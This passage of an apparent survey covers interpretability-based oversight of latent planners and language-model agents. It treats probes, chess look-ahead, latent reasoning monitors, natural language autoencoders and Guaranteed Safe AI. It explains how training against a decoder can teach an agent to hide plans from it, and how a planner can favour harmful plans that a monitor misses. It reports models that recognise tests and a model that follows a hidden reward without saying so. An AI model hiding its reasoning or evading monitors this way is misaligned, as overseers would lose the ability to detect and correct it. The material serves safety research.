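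Probes did worse on the second test. Editing box movements succeeded in 86.3% of cases with the channels and 82.5% with a probe. For the agent's own movements, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. Both are low partly because these channels only matter when the agent isn't pushing a box. Taufeeque and colleagues think the remaining gap arises because probes also give weight to channels that correlate with the plan but don't affect the move. An overseer with an accurate probe may therefore be monitoring some numbers that have no effect on what the agent does.

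Studying the circuit also showed that the agent usually takes the shorter route because that path is the first to connect a box with a target. The values in the path channels don't depend on a route's length, even though the agent lost 0.1 points for each step in training and behaves as if it had learned to value short routes. Nobody could have learned this by reading off the finished plan, and the researchers used it to make the agent take a longer route.

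The main mechanisms reappeared in four other networks trained from different random starting points. But 21 of the 96 channels have no clear meaning, and the network was unusually easy to study because it stores its plan in the layout of the board. Large language models have no such layout, and their developers have become less ambitious about tracing circuits. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from reverse-engineering whole networks, and Anthropic's team described a similar change a year later.

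### Look-ahead in a chess network

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for plans in Leela Chess Zero, the strongest chess engine based on a neural network. The engine normally searches through many continuations, but they switched this search off and studied the policy network, which suggests a move after a single pass. They used 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker version could not.

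In these puzzles, the third move is the one the player makes after the opponent's reply. A probe could read this move from the network's internal state with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% from a copy of the network with random weights.

For the causal test, the researchers made a small change to the board, such as removing a piece, that altered which move was best. They ran the network on the changed board and copied the numbers it computed for one square into a run on the original board. When they copied the square where the third move would land, the log-odds of the correct first move fell by 1.88 on average, enough to lower its probability from 50% to 13%. Copying the most influential unrelated square lowered the log-odds by 0.55, which would take 50% to about 37%. When they set to zero the single number that passes information from the third move's square to the first move's, the log-odds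 fell by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the network can process positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines of play, though this depends heavily on the position. The chess evidence is somewhat weaker than the Sokoban evidence because the chess researchers only showed that damaging the represented plan made the correct move less likely. The Sokoban researchers replaced the plan and saw the agent carry out the new one.

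Jenner and colleagues also left out every puzzle that the network got wrong. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied those puzzles in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*. They passed the state after each layer through the network's final move-selection step to see which move it would have produced at that point. In 8,648 puzzles, the state after an earlier layer produced the winning move, but the network's final output was a different move.

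Look-ahead seemed to work normally in these "forgotten" puzzles. A probe read the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles, and damaging the plan still made the correct first move less likely. But the network played a different move, usually a quiet one when the solution was a check, a capture or a sacrifice. In 63% of these puzzles, the correct move was still ahead just before the last step of the final layer.

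Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers had learned a general preference for safe play. When they reduced the weight that the network gives to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. The training objective did not favor caution in these puzzles, since the search that generates the network's training targets would have put 93% of its weight on the correct move.

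A monitor on the middle layers would have reported a real plan that passed the causal tests, but it would have predicted the wrong move. The network can represent a plan that influences its output without carrying that plan out. An overseer therefore has to compare decoded plans with actions, and shouldn't treat a decoded harmful plan as proof that the agent was about to act on it.

### Latent reasoning in language models

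*Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, August 2026) tested how much an overseer loses when a language model reasons in hidden states. It compared versions of a one-billion-parameter model. One version wrote out its reasoning, while two others, CODI and SIM-CoT, replaced the written steps with a few latent ones. CODI learns by matching one of its internal states, just before the answer, to that of a version that reasons in text. SIM-CoT also trains a decoder to turn each latent step back into the written step it replaces.

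The models answered mathematics problems and common-sense questions, sometimes with a hint that gave away the answer. A model counted as relying on the hint if adding it changed the model's answer to the hinted one. The monitor received only the run with the hint and had to judge whether the model had relied on it. Some models hardly used the hints at first, so the researchers trained them to.

They translated the latent steps in two ways. The first, vocabulary projection (also known as the logit lens), applies the model's output layer to a latent step and lists the most likely tokens. The second uses SIM-CoT's own decoder. They then trained some monitors on the resulting text and others directly on the model's activations (its internal numbers) at the answer.

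Each score below is the probability that a monitor rates a random case of hint reliance above a random case without it, so guessing would score 0.5. The scores for familiar data are calculated from the reported scores on new data and the reported changes.

| Reasoning | What the monitor reads | Maths, familiar | Maths, new | Questions, familiar | Questions, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written | Reasoning and answer | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
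| Written | Activations | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| CODI | Answer only | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| CODI | Vocabulary projection | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| CODI | Activations | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| SIM-CoT | Vocabulary projection | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| SIM-CoT | Its own decoder | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| SIM-CoT | Activations | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.53 |

On mathematics problems, vocabulary projection recovered most of what written reasoning provides, because the projected tokens often included numbers from the calculation. It added nothing on common-sense questions. SIM-CoT's decoder was trained to make latent steps readable, but it did worse than projection on mathematics problems and turned every latent step on common-sense questions into the same uninformative phrase about people.

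Reading activations usually worked best, but on new questions the activation monitor for SIM-CoT was barely better than guessing.

Ferreira and colleagues also explain why mathematics was easier. When a model that wrote out its reasoning relied on a hint, its answer contradicted its last calculated step in 79% of cases, compared with 4% when it did not rely on one. On common-sense questions, the chosen answer was missing from the reasoning in only 26% of hint-reliant cases and 7% of the others, because a model can find plausible support for almost any answer. When they replaced the reasoning in the hint-reliant cases with reasoning from an unrelated question, the text monitor's score rose from 0.68 to 0.82.

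The study concludes that the task and the monitor's access matter more than whether the model writes its reasoning down. This is encouraging, but the model was small and the monitor had to answer only one yes-or-no question about what caused an answer. Reading a long plan is much harder. The study also didn't include models with recurrent depth.

### Turning activations into sentences

Vocabulary projection gives single tokens, which leaves a lot to the reader. Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed at Anthropic, give whole paragraphs. The method works like this:

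1. Record an activation $h$, the list of numbers for one token at a middle-to-late layer of the model.
2. Give $h$ to a second copy of the model, the verbalizer, which writes a description.
3. Give only the description to a third copy, the reconstructor, which produces an estimate $\hat h$ of the original activation.
4. Train the verbalizer and the reconstructor together to make $\hat h$ close to $h$.

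The quality measure is the fraction of variance explained,

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat h\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar h\|^2},$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always returned the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The two copies first practise on summaries of ordinary text, which gets them to 0.3–0.4. Full training raises this to 0.6–0.8, so the descriptions still miss 20–40% of the variation.

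Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains that nobody knows what an activation really encodes, so a description counts as good if the activation can be accurately reconstructed from it. FVE measures the accuracy of that reconstruction, so a score of 0.7 doesn't mean that 70% of the description's statements are true. In principle, the verbalizer and reconstructor could develop a code that people can't understand. Training on summaries and a penalty for drifting from their style keep the text readable.

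The descriptions contain some invented claims. For a text about a historical dynasty, the verbalizer might name a king whom the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that themes are more reliable than details, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs across neighbouring tokens. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* calls descriptions plausible or implausible rather than true or false, because there is no independent record to check them against.

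Editing a description of a model's activation can show whether the model uses the information described. As Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme for "grab it", the description of its activation at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit to a mouse, edited related words to match, and reconstructed an activation from each version of the description. They then added the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activation at that one token. The model switched to a line ending in "mouse" or "house" about half the time, sometimes with odd results.

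*What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* describes a second test from the same research. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a function that rewarded even ones, and Claude almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. After the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and applied the difference, Claude gave an odd number.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, presented the J++ lens, which lists the concepts that a model represents at its intermediate layers. In their tests, it found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than earlier lenses did, though they describe the results as preliminary.

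Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text. Lindsey writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Lindsey considers the work urgent because Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve far more problems without writing out its reasoning than earlier Claude models could. The caution seems justified, because the translations can include invented details and edits work half the time.

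These tools also work only if the model can generate text. The verbalizer starts as a copy of the model whose activations it describes, and a copy of a robot's world model would lack that ability. An engineer would have to train a separate language model to describe the robot's latent states, probably on captioned recordings, and it could then describe only what the captions cover.

### Checking that the planner used the plan

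The main objection to all these methods is that a decoder can give a plausible explanation for an agent's choice that doesn't reflect how the agent made it. Suppose someone decodes the cart's plans B and C, sees that C ends in a collision, and concludes that the planner chose B to avoid hitting the wall. The decoded states are correct and the explanation fits them, but the explanation is false because the planner only compared distances from the mark. A small penalty on braking would make it choose C, even though the decoded states would stay the same.

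The most direct way to test such an account is to intervene, for example by changing the penalty. The overseer changes the supposed reason or the represented plan, keeps everything else the same, and checks whether the behaviour changes as the account predicts. The test needs random edits as a control, since these sometimes redirected the agent in Sokoban too. It also has to cover the cases that matter, because an edit that works in a hundred ordinary situations doesn't prove that the same representation determined the agent's behaviour in an unusual one.

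Overseers can also check a translation against facts that the decoder never received. A verbalizer gets an activation but not the text that produced it, so people can compare its claims with that text, which is how they found the invented kings. Similarly, they can check a robot's decoded speed against a separate speed sensor. For a plan, the most useful check is against what the agent does next, as long as the overseer records the decoded plan before the agent acts.

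The average match between decoded plans and actions can be misleading. Suppose decoded plans predict the next action correctly in 950 of 1,000 decisions. If 900 of the decisions are routine and all 50 errors fall among the 100 where the agent has a real choice, the decoder is right only half the time on those 100.

A third test is to plant a plan that the overseer knows and see whether someone using the decoder can find it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had AI agents investigate a model that researchers had trained to be misaligned for an earlier study. Agents with access to the descriptions found the root cause more often than agents with other tools, and could do so without seeing the training data. Planting a plan is easy with an explicit latent planner. The overseer swaps the cost function so that the robot heads somewhere else, then asks someone who doesn't know about the swap where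 it is going. But planted plans may be easier to find than ones that develop on their own, so this test may overestimate how well the decoder reveals the latter.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had no planted truth to check the descriptions against when they studied whether Claude suspected it was being tested without saying so. Instead, they checked whether the descriptions changed in the expected direction. The descriptions mentioned testing more often on test transcripts than on real conversations, and less often after the researchers made the test inputs more realistic. This supports using the tool to compare groups of transcripts, but it can't confirm what the model represented in any single transcript.

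### Why training against the decoder spoils it

Once a decoder works, a developer may be tempted to penalise the agent in training whenever it reveals a bad plan. The agent then minimises

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, d(z),$$

where $d(z)$ is the decoder's alarm score and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. It can lower the alarm score by giving up the plan, or by keeping the plan and representing it in a way that the decoder misreads. If the plan helps with the task, the second option costs less.

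Suppose a probe reads the cart's speed as $5(x-y)$, and training penalises plans in which the probe reads more than 1 metre per second at the wall. The encoder can learn to shrink the difference between $x$ and $y$ to a twentieth of its size. The latent state still encodes the speed, and the dynamics model and cost function can learn to multiply the difference by 20. The planner can then still choose a plan that hits the wall at 2 metres per second, but the probe reads 0.1.

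A new probe would find the speed again in this example. The speed may be harder to find in a large network, and if the developer also trains against the new probe, that training rewards hiding the speed from it too. Ferreira and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which training against a monitor made written reasoning less revealing, and others in which models learned to evade monitors of their activations.

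Adding the decoder's assessment of each plan to the cost function causes a similar problem without any training, because the search then favours harmful plans that the decoder mislabels as harmless. Developers can also cause it by accident if they discard every version of an agent that the decoder flags and release one that it doesn't. This selects for versions whose plans the decoder translates incorrectly, though more slowly than training would.

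Developers can therefore use a decoder most safely by having it alert people, keeping it out of training and search, and repeating the faithfulness tests after every update. A second decoder that plays no part in deciding which version to release can show whether the first has stopped working. Ferreira and colleagues suggest also reserving some latent steps for information that a monitor needs, and training the model to keep those steps readable. Nobody has yet shown that a model would keep using the reserved steps for its real reasoning if it could do the same reasoning in other steps.

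## From robots to general-purpose agents: which engineering assumptions still hold

Most methods for making a latent planner safer come from control engineering. Their guarantees depend on assumptions about the hazards, the model's errors and the agent's surroundings. Most of these assumptions hold fairly well for a warehouse robot, but fewer hold for an agent that works with software, institutions and people.

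Suppose one agent drives shelves around a warehouse where people also work, and another manages a company's servers. The second agent installs updates, moves data, gives staff access to files and decides which programs get computing power. It could be a latent planner or a language model, because the engineering assumptions mostly concern what an agent does and where.

| Assumption | Warehouse robot | Agent managing servers |
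|---|---|---|
| Someone can label the hazards | Mostly | Only some of them |
| The model's error has a known limit | Yes, within tested loads and speeds | For machines, but not for people or attackers |
| A safe backup action exists | Usually braking | Depends on what the agent is in the middle of |
| Harm appears within the planning horizon | Within seconds | Sometimes after months |
| Disturbances don't depend on the monitor | Largely true | False if the agent predicts its overseer |

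### Hazards that someone can label

An engineer can place a dummy in the robot's path, photograph the collision and label it unsafe. Harm on a server is often harder to see. Madapathi gives the example of an agent that changes how a database is organised. The change is valid and does what the user asked, but it silently removes a rule that keeps records consistent and that other services depend on. A reviewer has to know about those services to label the new state unsafe. Other harms depend on facts that aren't on the servers. A command that lets a manager read an employee's messages may be part of a lawful investigation or an abuse of power.

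One advantage of software is that much of its state already consists of named settings and records. In Madapathi's artificial systems with 10 variables, a planner that predicted the observed variables directly scored 0.25 for safety violations, where 0 would match planning with the true system. The same design with learned latent variables scored 0.68, because changing one latent number didn't correspond to changing one real variable. Correcting how it handled actions from outside lowered this to 0.34. This gives developers a reason to let a server agent plan with named settings where they exist.

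Engineers can also write exact rules when settings have names, but a rule covers only what its author thought to include. *Containment Verification* (2026) describes a method for proving that a software agent's actions stay within a checked boundary. In one test, the template for the rules had no field for one privileged action. The language model that wrote the formal description left the closest field empty, so the rule about that field was true in every state and checked nothing. A robot's filter has much the same problem when the encoder leaves a movable block out of its representation.

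### Errors with a known limit

An engineer can find out how wrong the robot's model can be by loading the robot with the heaviest shelf and driving it at top speed over the worst floor. The server agent's model also has to predict the behavior of staff, customers, other companies' software and attackers, and nobody can test the worst case for these.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, show how even rare errors add up. Suppose the model is wrong with a probability of at most $\epsilon$ at each step, and someone has proved that the agent is safe for $n$ steps according to the model. The agent is then safe in reality with a probability of at least

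$$(1-\epsilon)^n.$$

With $\epsilon = 0.0001$, the formula gives 99% for a robot trip of 100 steps but only 37% for a server project of 10,000 steps. It also requires a known $\epsilon$. An error rate measured in ordinary use doesn't apply when an attacker is looking for situations where the model is wrong. Wang and colleagues likewise warn that robustness to random faults is not evidence of robustness to an adversary who adapts.

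### A backup action that is safe

Safety filters rely on a backup policy. Braking usually works for the warehouse robot, but it doesn't work for every machine. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that switching off a self-driving car's controller during a journey would be unsafe, so the car needs a second system that can bring it to a safe state.

Stopping the server agent can itself do harm. If it stops halfway through moving customer records, some may be in both databases and others in neither. If it stops installing security updates, the servers remain open to attack. Undoing its work can also do harm. If the company takes 600 orders an hour and the agent makes a faulty change 40 minutes after the last backup, restoring the backup removes the fault but also loses 400 orders. Engineers can reduce these problems by allowing only changes that either complete fully or leave everything as it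 was, and by testing the procedure for undoing them before the agent starts. They can't do this for an email to a customer or a payment to another company.

Stopping may also come too late. At 10 gigabits per second, 10 gigabytes of customer data leave the company in 8 seconds, and nobody can recall them. A person who reads the alarm two minutes later can only limit further damage. Wang and colleagues note that two detectors can have similar accuracy scores even though one raises the alarm after the deadline for safe intervention. They therefore want developers to report that deadline and any harm done before the alarm. If the deadline passes before a person can react, an automatic check has to block the action before it happens.

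### Harm that appears within the horizon

A robot that plans a few seconds ahead can foresee most collisions. But the server agent might delete old backups to save money, which would do no harm until a disk failed eight months later. A planner that looks a week ahead would predict only the savings. A longer horizon would help little, because prediction errors grow with each step.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving an agent for a limited period. If nobody has verified it again by the end, it shuts down or switches to a safe mode. This makes each proof easier, but it protects against delayed harm only if the check at the end of the period can detect a state that will cause harm later. Where people understand how the harm comes about, they can use that knowledge to set a limit on the present state, such as "at least two tested backup copies exist at all times". The planner can check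 this limit at every step without predicting when a disk will fail. But someone must first think of the limit, so this solution again depends on labelling the hazard.

### Disturbances that do not depend on the monitor

A robot's choice of sensor doesn't affect the physical hazards around it. A wet floor, for example, is equally slippery whichever sensor the overseer chooses. Engineers rely on this when they measure a monitor's error rate in tests and expect the same rate in use. The assumption is a little weaker when people are involved, because they can change their behavior in response to the robot. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars as they get used to the cars, which could invalidate earlier safety figures. But such habits change slowly, so engineers can measure again.

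The server agent weakens this assumption much more. To predict whether a request will succeed, the agent has to predict whether staff will approve it and whether a monitor will block it, so its world model comes to include its overseer. Its planner then ranks plans partly by the overseer's expected reaction. This often makes the agent safer, because it avoids plans that people would refuse. But the same ranking also favours harmful plans that the overseer would mistakenly approve, even if nobody designed the agent to deceive.

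Suppose a monitor catches 98% of harmful plans when tested on a random sample. A planner then compares 1,000 plans, 100 of them harmful, and the monitor would miss two of the harmful ones. If the harmful plans achieve the task best and the planner expects blocked plans to fail, it chooses one of those two. The monitor would still catch 98% of the harmful plans in the set, but it misses the one the agent carries out.

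Calibrating on plans that the planner selects can restore exchangeability for an ordinary filter. It helps less with a general-purpose agent, which may also learn how the recalibrated monitor reacts. The agent may also behave differently during calibration. UK AISI reports that leading AI models are increasingly able to recognise tests and adjust their behaviour, so good test results may not show how a model behaves outside tests.

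Some limits don't depend on what the agent predicts. An agent without permission to read the payroll database doesn't gain it by modelling its overseer better. *Containment Verification* develops this idea into a proof that holds whatever the agent's aims are, as long as all its effects on the outside world pass through the checked boundary. The proof doesn't cover network access that bypasses the boundary, operating system flaws or hardware faults. It also doesn't cover honesty or manipulation, because judging these requires interpreting the agent's messages. A confined agent could therefore still persuade an employee to do something the agent isn't permitted to do.

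### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend engineering guarantees to much more capable systems. Their approach, Guaranteed Safe AI, surrounds an AI system with three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world;
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which proves that an output meets the specification according to the world model, or gives a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

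The verifier checks the AI system's outputs, and only those it approves take effect, so people don't need to be able to read the system. This is attractive for overseeing latent planners, but it requires a world model that is separate from the planner's own and that people can trust. Dalrymple and colleagues rate world models from level 0, where there is none, to level 5, where the specification has to hold in every possible world. A learned "black-box world simulator", which fairly describes a latent planner's own model, is at level 1. At level 3, human experts have audited the whole model.

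One of the paper's examples, managing a data centre, is close to the server agent's job. The specification covers business agreements, legal limits on computing and protection against break-ins. The world model covers how the centre separates its customers, allocates resources and secures its hardware, but it doesn't mention the staff who might grant the AI system an exception.

Dalrymple and colleagues propose to model people by listing what they might do, without assigning probabilities. If an employee might either approve or refuse a request, the verifier has to show that the plan is safe in both cases. This avoids having to predict the employee. It also partly solves the problem of an agent that predicts its overseer, because the proof holds however the overseer reacts. But a list of every mistake an employee could make might leave the agent with hardly any plans that pass.

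### What the programme has delivered

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million programme, to put these ideas into practice, with Dalrymple as its first director. ARIA originally planned a "gatekeeper" AI that would check other AI agents and provide guarantees like those for nuclear power and passenger aviation. To meet ARIA's test for success, the programme had to show that the gatekeeper worked in a safety-critical field.

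The programme has since changed direction twice. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) reports that in November 2025 Dalrymple cancelled the plan to develop specialised machine learning for the gatekeeper, because he expected ordinary frontier models to gain most of the necessary abilities soon. The £18 million for this work went to software tools for writing and checking proofs. ARIA then dropped a planned second round of projects on physical applications and made cybersecurity the priority.

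*Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, gives a further reason for the change. In it, Nora Ammann, Dalrymple's successor, judges timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. The programme now aims to make society more resilient by having AI agents produce software and control systems that come with proofs.

The results so far are modest. One team has interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes and begun working with companies on applications. Ammann still describes the main demonstrations as goals to meet before the programme ends in late 2027. The best precedent is an older American programme, HACMS, in which verified software withstood long attacks by professional testers, including on a helicopter with people on board.

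Verified software would help the company with the servers, because a firewall without exploitable bugs protects it from attackers and perhaps from its own agent. This makes the agent's surroundings safer but doesn't guarantee that the agent makes good decisions. The gatekeeper was supposed to guarantee that, but nobody has yet demonstrated a gatekeeper that does so for a general-purpose agent.

### Criticisms and replies

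Critics doubt that anyone can specify harm precisely enough. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that "harm" is vague and that a strong planner will exploit any gap between the specification and what people meant. Like LeCun's guardrail costs, a specification restricts only what someone has expressed. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that engineers can list the states that a particular system must not enter, such as an overloaded power line, instead of defining harm in general. It accepts that this won't work for chatbots or for problems that depend on what individual people do. By this standard, the approach suits the server agent when it allocates computing power but not when it decides who may read whose messages.

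The world model attracts even more criticism. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a software-testing library with about a million users, argues that using a world model only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. Another critic points out that when NASA verified the software of its Perseverance Mars lander, the proof covered only the program and did not show that the landing would succeed.

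A model can be useful without being exact, as long as the bounds it gives are correct. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees may be enough to prove that a machine won't overheat. Similarly, ruling out danger from a new virus may not require simulating a human body. It might be enough to show that none of the virus's proteins can get it into a human cell, although this test would also reject some useful gene therapies.

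This answers the demand for exactness, but someone still has to prove the limits are correct. The reply's own example of a good simplified model, for a table-tennis robot, has no certified error limit and would need a monitor to detect deviations. Hatfield-Dodds thinks proving DNA safe would require centuries of progress in biology. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a broad survey of research needs, says that world models with formal guarantees "remain challenging to construct".

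Hatfield-Dodds also objects that even a network with a few billion parameters is far too large for existing tools to verify. Guaranteed Safe AI largely avoids this problem by checking the network's proposals instead of its parameters. The proof can also be short. In one version, the verifier shows only that a simpler backup controller could still take over after the next two steps.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) presents an impossibility theorem for checks of this kind. A gatekeeper can still be safe by rejecting every program it can't certify, but it will then reject some safe programs too.

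Critics also worry that a capable AI could choose among acceptable answers in a way that causes effects nobody has checked. If the verifier can prove that only one answer is acceptable, the AI can only give that answer or decline, which gives it one bit of control. Most server problems have many acceptable solutions, so engineers could only limit how many the AI can choose from. With eight permitted plans, for example, the AI controls about three bits per decision.

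The objection about scale has weakened most since 2024, because AI systems have become much better at writing proofs. The objections about harm and the world model remain strong. Ammann makes the related point that as checking proofs gets easier, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to examine carefully.

### Safety cases and standards

Developers can also argue for safety without proving it mathematically. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each claim, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. UL 4600, a standard for evaluating autonomous products such as driverless vehicles, calls for a safety case. It doesn't prescribe a technology, so developers may use neural networks if the safety case covers them.

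ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken. For example, a camera may work exactly as designed and still fail to show a pedestrian against a low sun. Many failures of learned components are like this, since a network can give a wrong output for an unfamiliar scene without any part being broken. Developers who follow the standard look for the conditions that trigger such failures, and keep watching for new ones after release.

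A safety case for a latent planner would start with a bounded operating domain. For the warehouse robot, this might be dry floors, loads of up to 300 kilograms and speeds of up to 1.5 metres per second. A monitor would have to notice when the robot leaves this domain and trigger the backup in time. The case would then need evidence for claims such as these:

| Claim | Evidence | What could defeat it |
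|---|---|---|
| The latent state registers people in the way | Pairs of scenes with and without a person | Nobody tested a kneeling person |
| Model error stays within the filter's margin | Plans that the planner itself chose, carried out under supervision | Loads shift during sharp turns |
| Braking prevents collisions | Measured stopping distances | Worn brakes |
| The monitor notices when the model no longer fits | Deliberately staged faults | The monitor uses the planner's faulty camera |

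The server agent's domain is much harder to define in advance, because the agent changes it whenever it installs a program. A developer could more easily defend a case that covers only a few permissions, such as restarting programs and allocating memory, than one that covers running the servers in general. If the agent were a language model, the case should also state the model's opaque depth, which Redwood Research wants developers to disclose.

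Researchers have begun to write safety cases for such agents. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) presents one for a coding agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5. The case uses three lines of argument to support the claim that the probability of harm is below 1 in 40,000. One is that the agent is unable to deliberately sabotage a company's code. The case also lists possible objections, known as defeaters.

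Combining arguments makes such a low failure probability easier to reach. If any one of three arguments is enough to keep the system safe, and they fail independently, each can fail with a probability of about 1 in 34, since $34^3$ is roughly 40,000. But a latent planner's filter, monitor and decoder may all read the same latent state, in which case one fact missing from that state could make all three fail.

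To show by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that a robot causes harm in fewer than 1 in 40,000 shifts, a company would need about 120,000 shifts without harm. With 100 robots working three shifts a day, this would take 400 days, and an update to the model could invalidate the result.

Outside reviewers can find gaps a developer has missed. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that a model couldn't cause severe harm even if its aims were bad. The reviewers objected that the main claim was too broad because the evidence concerned only one kind of harm in one internal setting. They also pointed out that a model with no awareness of its situation might get the relevant information from its input. This weakness is especially serious for the server agent, which reads new documents and messages all day.

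### How much of the evidence concerns real harm

A safety case can be only as strong as the available evidence, and for latent planners most of it comes from a long way before the point where harm occurs. In their October 2026 survey, Wang and colleagues cite 163 works and distinguish four levels of evidence:

- at the model level, whether predictions and estimates of uncertainty are accurate;
- at the planning level, whether the planner ranks plans correctly;
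- at the behaviour level, what happens when the agent acts, including collisions and near misses;
- at the operational level, whether the system stays safe in continued use, with timely alarms, recovery and updates.

They don't count the studies at each level, but they report that many demonstrate a failure in the model or the planning, and fewer trace its effects on the agent's actions and later updates. At the operational level, most studies test one detector, one handover to a backup controller or one release. None of the evaluation methods they examined covers the whole chain from the latent state to physical harm, timely intervention and recovery across several releases.

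There is even less evidence for the server agent. The survey treats research on language-model agents as background unless that research tests a learned world model, and it warns against applying results from one field to another. A filter's success on a robot arm is therefore weak evidence that a similar filter would work for an agent that manages servers.

Wang and colleagues consider testing across versions the largest gap at the operational level. An update can change the latent state, the ranking of plans and the monitor's thresholds at once. They recommend running each new version alongside the old one without letting the new one act, and setting the pass marks before anyone sees the results. They count a return to the old version as successful only if the whole earlier system is running again before a deadline and passes a test. Such a return would restore nearly everything that matters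 for the warehouse robot, but the server agent's company would also have to find and undo the changes the faulty version had already made.
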